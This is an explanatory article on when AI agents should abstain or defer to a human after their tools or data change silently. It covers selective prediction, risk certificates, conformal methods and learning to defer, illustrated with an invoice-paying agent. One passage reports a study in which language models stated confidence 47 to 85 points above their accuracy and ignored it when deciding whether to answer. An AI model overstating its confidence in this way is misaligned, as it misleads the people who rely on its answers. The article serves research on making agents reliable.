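# When AI agents should halt or hand over a decision after their tools or data have changed

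## What an agent depends on and how it can change

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools and acting on what they return. A tool can be a database query, a search service, a payment system or any other program that the agent reaches through an application programming interface (API), the set of requests that a program accepts from other programs. Many tools belong to someone other than the agent's operator, and their owners can change them at any time without telling the operator. An agent that worked well last week can therefore make mistakes this week even though nobody has changed the agent itself.

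Selective prediction, the study of when a model should withhold an answer, predates AI agents. It was about sixty years old when *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) applied it to deep neural networks. Learning to defer is a newer field that studies models that may pass a case to someone else. Selective prediction offers rules with a mathematical guarantee on the error rate, but the guarantee assumes that future cases resemble past ones, and a changed tool can break that assumption.

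### The agent's loop and its dependencies

*MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which tools change between versions, describes an agent's working cycle. The program starts with the user's instruction and descriptions of the available tools. At each step, the model chooses an action and the server that hosts the tool executes it. The program then adds the result, called an observation, to the text the model reads before choosing its next action. The cycle ends when the model gives a final answer or reaches a limit on steps. The harness is the ordinary code around the model that runs these tool calls and can block or alter them.

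Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for connecting language models to outside systems. Under its specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), every tool has a unique name and metadata that describe its schema, meaning the names and types of the data it handles. MCP also provides for a plain-language description and, optionally, a schema for the output. A schema fixes only the form of the data. For example, it can require a field called `approved` to be either true or false, but it can't require "true" to keep the meaning it had when the engineers first read the documentation.

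An upstream dependency is anything the agent relies on but does not control. Examples include APIs, the data feeds behind them, the tool descriptions the agent reads, and the language model itself if another company hosts it and can update it without changing its name. These dependencies change often. Liu, Hu and colleagues traced the published versions of 515 MCP servers and found that developers had modified or deprecated 54.6% of the original tools by the latest version.

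### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a buyer uses an agent to pay its suppliers, who upload invoices to a platform that another firm runs. For each open invoice, the agent receives a record with the supplier's name, the amount, the due date, a bank account and a field called `approved`. When the buyer's engineers connected the agent, `approved` meant that an employee of the buyer had checked the invoice against the order and the delivery. The agent pays an invoice if `approved` is true and nothing else in the record looks wrong.

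Later, to speed up its service, the platform starts setting the same flag automatically when invoices from some suppliers arrive. The field keeps its name and type, every request still succeeds, and the records look the same. But nobody at the buyer has reviewed these invoices. The agent pays them, even though some are duplicates and others bill for goods that never came.

For each invoice, the agent can act, abstain or defer. Acting means either paying the invoice or returning it to the supplier as faulty. Abstaining means leaving it untouched. Deferring means passing the decision to another named party, such as a clerk in the accounts department or a stronger model.

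*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines abstention as a decision to refuse, ask for clarification or otherwise withhold a critical action when the result would be incorrect, harmful or unjustified by what the agent knows. (A request for clarification that goes to a named person is also a deferral in the sense above.) The paper gives two reasons why abstaining is harder for an agent than for a model that answers questions: the agent may discover the reason to stop only after several tool calls, and its action may be irreversible. For example, an agent that cancels a traveller's flight before checking for seats on the next one may find that there are none and be unable to undo the cancellation. The benchmark sorts tools into lookup tools, which only read; verify tools, which check a condition; and commit tools, which change something. The invoice agent looks up a record and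 may verify a bank account, and a mistake in either step does little harm. Payment is the commit step, so the agent has to choose between acting, abstaining and deferring before it pays.

Deferral adds a second decision-maker. In *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017), the model either predicts or outputs "PASS", and after a PASS the outside decision-maker's answer becomes the whole system's answer. An older approach, rejection learning, gives the model a fixed penalty for every case it declines. Learning to defer replaces that penalty with the loss the outside party would incur on the case, so an uncertain model should still decide for itself where the other party would do worse. The other party may be a human or another model, according to *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026). A clerk who sees and trusts the same `approved` flag would be a poor choice to decide on the invoices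 in question.

### Four things that can alter

The first is the **interface**, through which the agent calls a tool. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy, 2026) represents it as a triple (d, s, C), where d is the description, s is the argument schema and C is the list of candidate tools that the model can see. An interface change alters one or more of these but not what the tool does. For example, a developer might rename a parameter or add a second tool with a similar description.

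**Behaviour** changes when a tool handles the same request differently. For example, a search that used to return every match may now stop after the first hundred, or a hosted model may answer differently after an update.

The **frequency of each kind of input** can change while the tools stay the same. If the platform signs up a thousand small building firms, the agent will receive many more handwritten invoices and part-payments.

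The last thing that can change is **meaning**, when a field, code or tool keeps its form but stands for something else, as with the `approved` flag. The distinction between meaning and behaviour is not always clear, since the platform's software does behave differently once it sets the flag on receipt. A rough test is whether the response meets the tool's current specification. It doesn't after a behaviour fault, but it does after a meaning change, because the specification itself has changed.

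Changes also differ in whether anyone would notice them. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) injects both loud and quiet faults into agents' tools. A loud fault gives the agent an error message, for example when a call times out, a tool has vanished from the list, or the server rejects a call with an unrecognised argument. With a quiet fault, the call succeeds and the result has the right type and shape, but a number is off by 20 to 60 percent or a list is missing an entry.

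The tool's owner often determines whether a change is loud or silent. A renamed parameter is loud if the server rejects unknown names and silent if the server ignores them. *SilentProbe* (Ye and Dang, 2026) shows the silent case with four calls to one commercial search API. A search for vice-presidents returned 28,417 results with the range of company sizes written as "51,200". With the range written as "51-200", it returned 160,884, the same number as a search with no range. The server had dropped the filter it could not read, yet it returned HTTP 200, the status code for success, for both spellings. If the vendor had switched from hyphens to commas, an agent still using hyphens would have received no error.

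*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) defines a silent API failure as a response with a success status whose content does not answer the request. The paper reports at least one such failure in 11 of the 15 public research APIs probed. A silent change is a broader category: any change in a dependency that produces no error and leaves the responses looking normal, even if they still answer the request. The invoice agent, for example, requests the value of `approved` and receives it, but the value does not mean what the buyer's engineers took it to mean.

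### Coverage, selective risk and calibration data

To state what a guarantee promises, let X stand for everything in front of the agent when it decides on a case, and Y for the right decision. For an invoice, X is the record together with whatever else the agent has looked up, and Y is "pay" or "send back". P(X, Y) is the probability distribution from which the cases come. The model proposes a decision f(X) and attaches a confidence score κ(X) to it. The policy compares the score with a threshold θ:

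g(X) = 1 (act) if κ(X) ≥ θ, and g(X) = 0 (abstain or defer) otherwise.

Coverage is the share of cases on which the system acts itself. Selective risk is the share of errors among those cases. In the notation of Geifman and El-Yaniv, with E for the average over P and a loss ℓ that equals 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one,

coverage: φ = E[g(X)]

selective risk: R = E[ℓ(f(X), Y) · g(X)] / φ.

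If the agent receives 1,000 invoices, decides 800 of them itself and gets 8 of those wrong, its coverage is 0.8 and its selective risk is 8/800, or 1%. The risk does not include the 200 invoices it left undecided. Under this loss, a wrong payment of €50 counts as much as one of €50,000, so a buyer who cares about the size of errors needs a different ℓ.

Raising the threshold either lowers coverage or leaves it unchanged. It lowers risk only if the score ranks right decisions above wrong ones. In the invoice example the score may not do this, because the agent computes it from the same record that contains the misleading flag.

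Calibration data are labelled past cases (x₁, y₁), …, (xₘ, yₘ), which the operator uses to set θ. For the buyer, they might be last year's invoices, each with the verdict an auditor later reached. The operator can also use such data to issue a certificate, a statement at a given confidence level that the selective risk stays within a limit. Geifman and El-Yaniv assume that the m cases are independent draws from P and measure the risk under the same P. This means that last year's invoices and next month's must come from the same distribution.

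A weaker condition is enough for many results of this kind. Cases are exchangeable if their order carries no information. Formally, as Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, define it, random variables Z₁, …, Zₙ are exchangeable if for every permutation σ of the indices

(Z₁, …, Zₙ) has the same distribution as (Z_σ(1), …, Z_σ(n)).

Each Zᵢ here is a pair (Xᵢ, Yᵢ). Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but exchangeable draws need not be independent. If an auditor pulls invoices at random from a box without putting any back, the draws are exchangeable, yet each one affects what remains for the next. A pile of invoices that spans the platform's rule change is not exchangeable, because the flagged invoices that no employee has checked are all at the recent end, and shuffling would destroy that pattern.

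The word "coverage" has a second, unrelated sense in conformal prediction, a family of methods that output a set of possible answers C(X) in place of a single one. There it denotes the probability that the set contains the right answer, and the usual aim is

P(Yₙ₊₁ ∈ C(Xₙ₊₁)) ≥ 1 − α,

where α is an error level that the user picks, such as 0.1. The name set coverage keeps the two apart. They can even pull in opposite directions. A method that always outputs the set {pay, send back} has perfect set coverage, and an agent that acts only when the set contains a single answer would then have a coverage of zero.

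### Covariate shift and concept shift

The joint distribution of inputs X and right decisions Y splits into two factors, P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X). P(X) is how often each input occurs, and P(Y|X) gives the right decision for each input. Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates it with a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and is then given only cartoons, which look different but should still be labeled the same way. Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X), so the same input now calls for a different decision.

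Papers use these names differently. *Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) applies "concept drift" to any change in the joint distribution, including a change in P(X) alone, which it also calls virtual drift. *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis* (2021) reserves "real concept drift" for a change in P(Y|X) with P(X) fixed. The definition above doesn't require P(X) to stay fixed, because some concept shifts change it too, as *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) notes. The platform's new rule probably causes such a shift, because once invoices receive the flag on arrival, a larger share will carry it, unless these suppliers' invoices nearly always passed the check anyway.

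Lu and colleagues trace many such drifts to hidden variables, which nobody can measure directly. For example, a user's mood affects what they want to watch, but a recommender system has no access to it, so the right recommendation for an identical profile changes from one evening to the next. In the invoice example, the hidden variable is the platform's rule for setting the flag. If the record also had a field naming the person who approved the invoice, with "automatic" as a new entry, the change would show up in X, and the concept shift would become a covariate shift. That shift would still be hard to handle, because the calibration data would contain no invoice with that entry. The kind of shift an upstream change causes therefore depends partly on what the agent can see.

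| What alters | Example for the invoice agent | Loud or silent | P(X) | P(Y\|X) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interface | The platform renames a search parameter | Loud if the server rejects the old name, silent if it ignores it | Changes | Stays, if the agent reads the new description |
| Behaviour | The search for earlier payments stops after 100 results | Silent here; a timeout would be loud | Usually changes | Usually changes |
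| Frequency of inputs | Many small building firms join the platform | Silent | Changes | Stays, if the record holds all that matters |
| Meaning | The platform sets `approved` on receipt | Silent by definition | May change | Usually changes |

The kind of shift can depend on the conditions in the last column. The tool description is part of X, so after a parameter is renamed, an agent that reads the current description gets a new input to which the old logic still applies. An agent that works from a stored copy of last year's documentation gets the same input as before, but the correct call has changed, which is a concept shift. The truncated search affects the decision to pay, because "No earlier payment found" is no longer good evidence that an invoice is not a duplicate when the supplier has several hundred past payments.

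A new mix of inputs can also change P(Y|X). Besides the two kinds of shift above, the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) lists label shift, in which the proportions of the right answers change but the inputs belonging to each answer look the same as before. If fraudsters discover the platform and send ten times as many fake invoices, each as convincing as the earlier fakes, an invoice with a given appearance is more likely to be fake than it was. The best decision for some of the records may therefore change even though no tool has changed.

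## Setting a threshold for acting and certifying its error rate

An operator who knows the loss from an error, the loss from abstaining and the probability that each decision is right can calculate the threshold θ at which the agent should act. Operators rarely know all three, so most methods set θ from calibration data and certify the resulting error rate.

### Chow's rule

The calculation goes back to work on machines that read characters. Chow (1957) assigned weights to errors, to rejections (characters the machine declines to read) and to correct readings, and looked for the system with the lowest expected loss. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* credits the cost-based model of rejection to a later paper of his, from 1970. Under Chow's rule, a system abstains when the expected loss from an error exceeds the cost of abstaining. Let p be the probability that the proposed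 decision is right, L the loss from a wrong decision and c the cost of abstaining. The system then acts when

(1 − p) · L ≤ c, or equivalently p ≥ 1 − c/L.

Suppose a wrong decision costs the buyer €500 on average, and leaving an invoice untouched costs €10 in late fees and extra work. The agent should act only if p is at least 1 − 10/500, or 0.98. It needs to know only whether p reaches that threshold, not its exact value. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with L = 1 and c = 0.2, where the decision is the same whether p is 0.88 or 0.96 because both are above 0.8.

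The rule needs inputs that an operator may not have. Chow took the statistics of the noise as given, whereas an agent's operator has only a score, which may be far from p. Costs can be just as hard to specify. Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of an autopilot that hands a car back to its driver, and ask how anyone would quantify the cost of that. They set a limit on the selective risk instead.

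### The risk-coverage curve

A selective predictor is a pair (f, g), where f is the model and g is the rule for acting on its decisions. If f and the confidence score stay fixed, each value of θ gives one coverage and one selective risk. Plotting risk against coverage for all values of θ produces the risk-coverage curve. At full coverage, the selective risk equals the ordinary error rate of f.

According to *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024), an operator can pick a point on the curve either by setting a limit on the risk and maximising coverage, or by setting a minimum coverage and minimising the risk. A buyer whose clerks can handle only 400 of every 1,000 invoices might prefer to set a minimum coverage of 60%. The certificates below start from a limit on the risk, written α.

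With a good score, selective risk tends to rise with coverage, but it can sometimes fall. Suppose the agent acts on 100 invoices and gets one wrong. If a higher threshold excludes 50 of the correct decisions but not the error, the selective risk doubles from 1% to 2%. A stricter threshold is therefore not always safer, which complicates several of the proofs below.

### Selection with Guaranteed Risk

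The observed risk on the calibration data is only an estimate, and an operator who tries many thresholds and keeps the best-looking one will tend to pick one that was lucky. Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm, Selection with Guaranteed Risk, allows for both problems. Its inputs are a trained model, a confidence score, m calibration cases, the limit α and a permitted failure probability δ. It works as follows:

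1. Sort the m cases by confidence score.
2. Set θ to the score of the case in the middle of the current search range, and count the n cases at or above θ and the e errors among them.
3. Compute an upper bound b on the true selective risk at this θ.
4. If b is below α, continue the search among lower thresholds, which give more coverage. Otherwise continue among higher ones. Repeat from step 2 for k rounds, where k is log₂ m rounded up.

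The bound b in step 3 is the solution of

Σ C(n, j) · bʲ · (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ/k, with the sum running from j = 0 to e.

The left side is the probability that a system with a true error rate of b makes at most e errors in n independent cases. A higher true error rate would make so few errors even less likely. The bound is exact because it uses the binomial distribution rather than an approximation. Dividing δ by k corrects for trying k thresholds. If each bound fails with probability at most δ/k, the probability that any fails is at most δ.

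Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the algorithm on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with about 5,000 images for calibration and another 5,000 for testing. The underlying network classified 93.54% of images correctly. With α = 1% and δ = 0.001, the selective classifier acted on 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. With α = 2%, it acted on 84.7% and got 1.49% of those wrong.

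The proof's weak point is that it applies the binomial bound as if each threshold had been fixed before anyone saw the labels. From the second round on, the search picks thresholds using the errors it has already counted. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, avoid this problem in their theorem, which fixes K candidate thresholds in advance, computes the bound for each with δ/K, and takes the passing candidate with the most coverage. However, their pseudocode tries every observed score at the full δ, which the theorem doesn't cover. They name exchangeability as their assumption, but their proof relies on independent draws, a stronger condition.

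### A certificate for 600 invoices

Suppose an auditor has labelled 1,000 of last year's invoices, and the buyer fixed θ before seeing the labels. At this threshold the agent acts on 600 invoices and gets 6 wrong, so coverage is 60% and the observed selective risk is 6/600, or 1%. There is only one threshold, so k = 1. Solving the equation above with n = 600, e = 6 and δ = 0.05 gives b ≈ 1.96%. The buyer can state with 95% confidence that the agent's selective risk at this threshold is below 2%, provided that future invoices come from the same distribution.

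A seventh error would raise the bound to about 2.2%, just over the 2% limit. Searching over thresholds also raises the bound. If the buyer had chosen θ from ten candidates, each bound would have to hold at δ = 0.005, and 6 errors in 600 would give about 2.6%. The agent could then make at most 3 errors for the bound to stay below 2%.

Dong and Shinnou also offer a simpler bound, based on Hoeffding's inequality, that adds √(ln(1/δ)/2n) to the observed risk. On the same data, this bound is 6.0%, three times the exact bound.

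The precision of the error estimate depends on the number of accepted cases. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) shows that estimates of selective risk become unstable at very low coverage because few cases remain. If the agent had acted on only 60 of the 1,000 invoices and made no mistakes, the exact upper bound on its error rate would still be 4.9%.

The limit α should also be fixed beforehand. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) points out that methods such as Selection with Guaranteed Risk control the risk for one target specified in advance. A buyer who reruns the search with looser limits until one passes has tried more thresholds than the correction allowed for.

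### Learn Then Test

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats the problem as hypothesis testing. For each candidate threshold, the null hypothesis is that the risk exceeds α. A small p-value is evidence against that hypothesis, and the procedure returns every threshold whose null hypothesis it can reject. In the invoice example with α = 2%, an agent with a true error rate of exactly 2% would make six or fewer errors on 600 invoices with probability 0.044. This is below 0.05, so the threshold passes, which agrees with the bound of 1.96%.

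The procedure has to keep the probability of even one wrong rejection below δ. The simplest way is the Bonferroni correction, which compares each p-value with δ divided by the number of candidates. Rejections therefore become harder as the list of candidates grows. Angelopoulos and colleagues tried 1,001 thresholds on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, with δ = 0.1, so the Bonferroni correction would require p-values below about 0.0001.

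Fixed-sequence testing avoids the division. The operator orders the thresholds without looking at the calibration data, usually from most to least promising, then tests each one at the full δ and stops at the first failure. A very strict threshold is a risky starting point because it may accept too few cases to pass any test. With α = 2% and δ = 0.05, a threshold that accepts fewer than 149 calibration invoices fails even if the agent made no errors on them, so the buyer should start with one that accepts well over 149.

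Learn Then Test also works for losses other than right or wrong, provided the operator can compute a valid p-value. For a loss between 0 and 1, the paper derives one from a concentration inequality. The buyer could therefore weight each error by the invoice amount, up to a maximum. The buyer could also set several limits at once, such as 1% on wrong payments and 5% on invoices wrongly returned to suppliers. A threshold then passes only if the larger of its two p-values is small enough. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the thresholds the procedure returns are safe, so the operator may choose any of them, even after comparing their performance on the same data.

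### Conformal risk control and conformal abstention

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, offer a different kind of guarantee, one that needs only exchangeable data. Write R̂(θ) for the average loss over all n calibration cases at threshold θ, and B for the largest possible loss. The method picks the lowest θ for which

n/(n + 1) · R̂(θ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α,

and the expected loss on the next case is then at most α.

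The guarantee comes from treating the next case as part of the calibration data. All n + 1 cases are exchangeable, so the new one is equally likely to be any of them. A threshold that kept the average loss over all n + 1 cases at or below α would therefore also keep the expected loss on the new case at or below α. The operator cannot compute that threshold because the new case has no label yet, so the formula uses the worst possible loss, B, for that case and gives a threshold at least as high. The guarantee still holds at this threshold if raising the threshold never increases the loss.

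Selective risk doesn't meet that last condition, as the 100 invoices showed. The paper proves that if a stricter setting can raise the loss, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to B, whatever α the operator picked.

Conformal abstention avoids this difficulty by counting errors differently. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) applies conformal risk control to a language model that may decline to answer. A query has a loss of 1 if the model answers it wrongly and 0 if it answers correctly or abstains. Raising the threshold can only turn answers into abstentions, so the loss never rises and the guarantee holds. But the guarantee limits wrong answers as a share of all queries, including those the model declined. For the invoice agent, that share is 6/1,000, or 0.6%, and the formula would allow its threshold for any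 α of at least 7/1,001, or about 0.7%.

The difference matters most at low coverage. An agent that acts on 10% of its invoices and gets a tenth of those wrong has an error rate of 1% over all invoices. That figure may satisfy a buyer who cares about total losses, but a buyer who wants to trust each payment will care about the 10% error rate among the invoices the agent acted on.

The conformal guarantee also holds on average over the calibration sets the operator might have drawn, so a particular set may yield a threshold with a risk above α. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues show that the guarantee alone implies only that the risk for a single set is below α/δ with probability at least 1 − δ. For α = 0.7% and δ = 0.05, that limit is 14%. They also describe tighter high-probability bounds, which need either split data or a larger safety margin.

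More recent papers try to extend the average guarantee to selective risk itself. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) separates the original proof into two steps. The first shows that a loss that never rises makes the choice of threshold stable, meaning that adding or removing one case hardly affects the resulting risk. The second shows that this stability controls the risk. Other losses can therefore qualify if someone can show that the choice of threshold is stable.

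The Linear Expectation Constraints method adds 1 − α for every error among the accepted cases, subtracts α for every correct decision, and takes the most permissive threshold at which the total is −1 or less. The invoice agent's total at α = 2% is 6 · 0.98 − 594 · 0.02 = −6, so its threshold qualifies. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) constructs a case with independent draws in which this earlier rule exceeds the target risk. The paper's remedy starts from a threshold that separate data have shown to be safe by some margin, and lets the search go only a limited number of cases beyond it. In the paper's question-answering experiments, this increased coverage when the margin was comfortable and did little when it was small.

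### Limits of the certificate

The bound of 1.96% applies to the average over all the invoices the agent accepts, not to any single invoice. An invoice that barely clears the threshold may be far riskier than a routine bill from a supplier the buyer has used for years.

The bound also does not apply to subgroups. Suppose 30 of the 600 accepted invoices came from new suppliers and all 6 errors were among them. The agent would be wrong on 20% of new suppliers' invoices, but the certificate would not change. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) aims to control the error rate within groups. This is difficult with little data, since a separate exact bound for a group of 30 accepted invoices would be 9.5% even if the agent had made no errors on them.

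Any certificate also depends on the labels. If the auditor missed some duplicates, the 1.96% is a limit on how often the agent disagrees with the auditor rather than how often it is wrong. Language-model experiments have a similar problem when a program decides whether an answer matches the reference. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues count an answer as correct if its similarity to the reference passes a cut-off, and they need a second calibration to set that cut-off.

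If the platform changes what `approved` means, the recorded bound stays at 1.96% regardless of the agent's real error rate. Weighted versions of these methods can correct for some changes in the mix of inputs.

### Where the confidence score comes from

All these procedures accept any score, and the certificate holds even if the score is poor, but a poor score lowers coverage. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measure this loss of coverage against a perfect ranking, in which every correct decision scores higher than every wrong one. A model that is right on a share *a* of all cases could then act on that share without error. For the CIFAR-10 network, which is right on 93.54% of images, that would mean 93.54% coverage with no errors. In Geifman and El-Yaniv's test, it got 3.8% wrong at 93.2% coverage.

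Rabanser and Papernot trace the gap to noisy labels, a model too weak for the task, ranking errors, small samples, and a remainder that includes shifts in the data. They also find that recalibrating the score, a common remedy, has little effect. Recalibration might, for instance, lower all the scores so that cases scored 0.9 are right 90% of the time. If it keeps the cases in the same order, the agent still accepts the same invoices at any given coverage. Recalibration does matter for Chow's rule, which computes its threshold from costs and needs a score close to the true probability.

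For a language model, the score usually comes from one of three sources. **Token probabilities** are the probabilities the model assigns to each piece of text it produces. They require no extra calls to the model, but some providers of hosted models restrict access to them. They also depend heavily on answer length, so a long correct answer can have a lower total probability than a short wrong one.

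**Agreement across samples** requires several answers to the same query. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues have the model compare its own answers, then score the chosen answer by how many others match it. They compared this score with token probabilities on two sets of questions, using Google's Gemini Pro. The two methods did about equally well on TriviaQA, which has short answers. On Temporal Sequences, which has long answers, the model could abstain considerably less often with the agreement score. The method requires more computation, since comparing every pair among ten answers takes dozens of extra calls. It also fails when the model is consistently wrong. If ten samples all rely on the same misleading `approved` flag, they will probably all recommend payment.

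**Stated confidence** is the simplest to obtain, because the operator only has to ask the model how sure it is. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether models act on the confidence they state. They told ten models that a correct answer earned 1 point, an abstention earned 0, and a wrong answer lost λ points, with λ as high as 100. Under Chow's rule, a model should answer only if its confidence is at least λ/(1 + λ), which is 0.91 for λ = 10 and 0.99 for λ = 100.

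The models almost never abstained, however high the penalty. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult set of questions, their decisions at penalties of 10 and above matched the rule for their own stated confidence only 12% to 62% of the time. Explicitly telling them to use that confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference. The researchers then applied the rule outside the model, using ordinary code to block answers whose stated confidence fell below the threshold. This improved every model's score. GPT-5-nano's average, scaled by the size of the penalty, rose from −0.69 to −0.004.

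Yet all ten averages remained below zero, the score for abstaining on every question. The models' stated confidence was much too high, differing from their actual accuracy by an average of 47 to 85 percentage points, depending on the model. A threshold computed from costs depends on stated confidence being accurate. Setting the threshold on calibration data removes that requirement, because it would reject the whole range of scores in which the model is often wrong. The ten models date from 2025, and their successors may behave differently. For an invoice agent built on any of the ten, the evidence favours putting the threshold in the harness and setting it from audited invoices.

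## Learning when to defer, and what happens when the reviewer changes too

A threshold for abstaining takes into account only the agent's chance of being right, but a decision to defer should also take into account the other party's. Suppose the agent is right on 80% of foreign invoices and the clerk on 70%. A 98% threshold would stop the agent from acting on them, but sending them to the clerk would produce more errors than letting the agent decide.

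### The combined loss and the deferral rule

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, define a loss for the agent and the reviewer together. Let M be the reviewer's decision, and let g(X) equal 1 if the agent acts and 0 if it defers. If every error costs 1, the combined loss is

L(f, g) = E[ 1{f(X) ≠ Y} · g(X) + 1{M ≠ Y} · (1 − g(X)) ],

where 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. The first term counts the agent's errors on the cases it decides, and the second counts the reviewer's errors on the cases it passes on.

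To minimise this loss, the agent should propose the most probable decision for each input x and defer when

P(M = Y | X = x) ≥ max_y P(Y = y | X = x).

An agent should defer when, on cases that look like the current one, the reviewer is more likely to be right than the agent's best decision. There is no fixed confidence threshold, so even an agent that is 97% sure should defer to a reviewer who is right 99% of the time.

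Replacing the reviewer's error in the formula with a constant cost gives the older problem that Chow's rule solves. The framework also allows a fee for each consultation. If an error costs €500 and a clerk's check costs €10, the buyer gains from deferral only when the clerk is more than 2 percentage points (10/500) more likely than the agent to be right. If the clerk is always right, the agent should defer when its own chance of being right is below 98%, which is Chow's threshold.

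### Training a model to defer

An operator rarely knows either probability and has to learn the rule from past cases. Each training case consists of the input x, the right decision y and the reviewer's decision m. For the buyer, these are an old invoice, the auditor's verdict and the clerk's decision at the time.

A natural approach is to train one model to predict the right decision and another to predict whether a human expert will get it right, then compare their confidence to decide whether to defer. Mozannar and Sontag show that this can fail when the first model is too simple to learn every case, because it uses its limited capacity on cases the expert would handle anyway. In their example, the expert classifies the larger of two groups perfectly, and the model can only draw a straight line between classes. A line fitted to both groups fails to separate the classes in either. The best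 solution leaves the larger group to the expert and fits the line to the smaller one.

Finding that solution means training the decision and the deferral together. The combined loss is hard to minimise directly because it counts whole errors, so a small adjustment to the model usually leaves it unchanged and gives the training algorithm no direction to follow. A surrogate loss is a smoother function that training can minimise in its place. Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate treats "defer" as one more possible answer. In the invoice example, the model gives a score z to each of "pay", "send back" and "defer", and the softmax function turns these scores into positive shares that add up to 1:

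π_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

The surrogate loss on one past case is then

−log π_y − 1{m = y} · log π_defer.

The first term is the usual loss for training a classifier, and it is small when the right decision y has a large share. The second term is small when "defer" has a large share, but it applies only if the reviewer got the case right. If the reviewer was wrong, the model therefore learns only to make the right decision itself. If the reviewer was right, both terms apply, and a larger share for y leaves less for "defer" because the shares add up to 1.

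This competition produces the right comparison. Let q be the chance that the reviewer is right on input x. Averaged over many cases with that input, the loss is smallest when

π_y = P(Y = y | x) / (1 + q) and π_defer = q / (1 + q).

The ideal shares for "defer" and for each decision have the same denominator, so "defer" has the largest share exactly when q, the probability that the clerk is right, exceeds the probability that any single decision is right. Suppose "pay" is right with probability 0.90, "send back" with probability 0.10, and the clerk is right with probability 0.95. The ideal shares are 0.46, 0.05 and 0.49, so the system defers. The surrogate is therefore consistent, meaning that if we minimise it over all possible models, the resulting model makes the same decisions as the optimal rule.

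That result is weaker in practice because training searches only a limited class of models, H. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) notes that this surrogate and its extensions to several experts lack a property called realizable H-consistency. The property means that if some model in H makes no errors when combined with the reviewer, minimising the surrogate within H also leads to an error-free system. Without it, training may miss such a model even when H contains one.

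A buyer whose agent runs on another company's language model usually can't retrain that model. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage alternative in which the predictor and the experts stay fixed and training changes only the rule that allocates cases. The agent then can't adapt to the clerk's weaknesses, but the buyer only needs to add a small model to the harness.

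### The reviewer as a dependency

The system relies on the reviewer much as it relies on an API. In the earlier example, the agent acted on 600 of 1,000 invoices and got 6 wrong. If a clerk decides the other 400 and gets 2% wrong, that adds 8 errors, and the system's overall error rate is 1.4%. If the clerk's error rate rises to 10%, the overall rate rises to 4.6%. The agent's certificate remains valid in both cases, because selective risk does not include the deferred invoices.

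Reviewers change for ordinary reasons. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. Clerks also go on holiday and leave for other jobs, and an update can change a hosted model that acts as the reviewer.

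Joint training can make a change of reviewer more harmful. If a specialist clerk reliably handles foreign invoices, training with the surrogate loss makes the model more likely to defer on them, and Mozannar and Sontag describe an optional weight that makes the model learn even less from those cases. A model trained this way may make poor decisions on foreign invoices when the specialist leaves.

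### Reviewers whose accuracy drifts

Mou and colleagues adapt the deferral rule to a reviewer whose accuracy varies with time t. The system should defer when

P_t(M_t = Y | X = x) ≥ max_y P(Y = y | X = x).

Only the reviewer's accuracy changes over time. Suppose the agent is right on 93% of one kind of invoice, while the clerk is right on 97% in the morning and 88% in the evening. These invoices should then go to the clerk in the morning and stay with the agent in the evening. Tracking the clerk's accuracy is useful only if it is sometimes higher than the agent's and sometimes lower.

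The paper tests two ways to learn this rule. The per-step version has a separate "defer" score for each position in a working session. The history-based version uses a recurrent neural network, which carries forward a summary of earlier steps. At each step, it combines that summary with the current input and the most recent feedback on whether the expert was right. It receives this feedback only for cases it deferred, and reuses the last known result for the others.

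The main experiment used CIFAR-10 photographs and simulated experts based on the records of three human annotators, who had each labelled 200 images in a row. Mou and colleagues turned each record into a curve of accuracy over 50 steps and had a simulated expert follow it. They compared both versions with standard learning to defer, which does not account for time.

| Annotator whose accuracy the expert follows | Standard | Per-step | History-based |
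|---|---|---|---|
| No. 454: nearly perfect, then a sharp decline | 90.4% | 93.8% | 93.7% |
| No. 1004: a brief lapse, then recovery | 91.5% | 93.5% | 93.7% |
| No. 54: early improvement, late decline | 93.9% | 94.9% | 94.8% |

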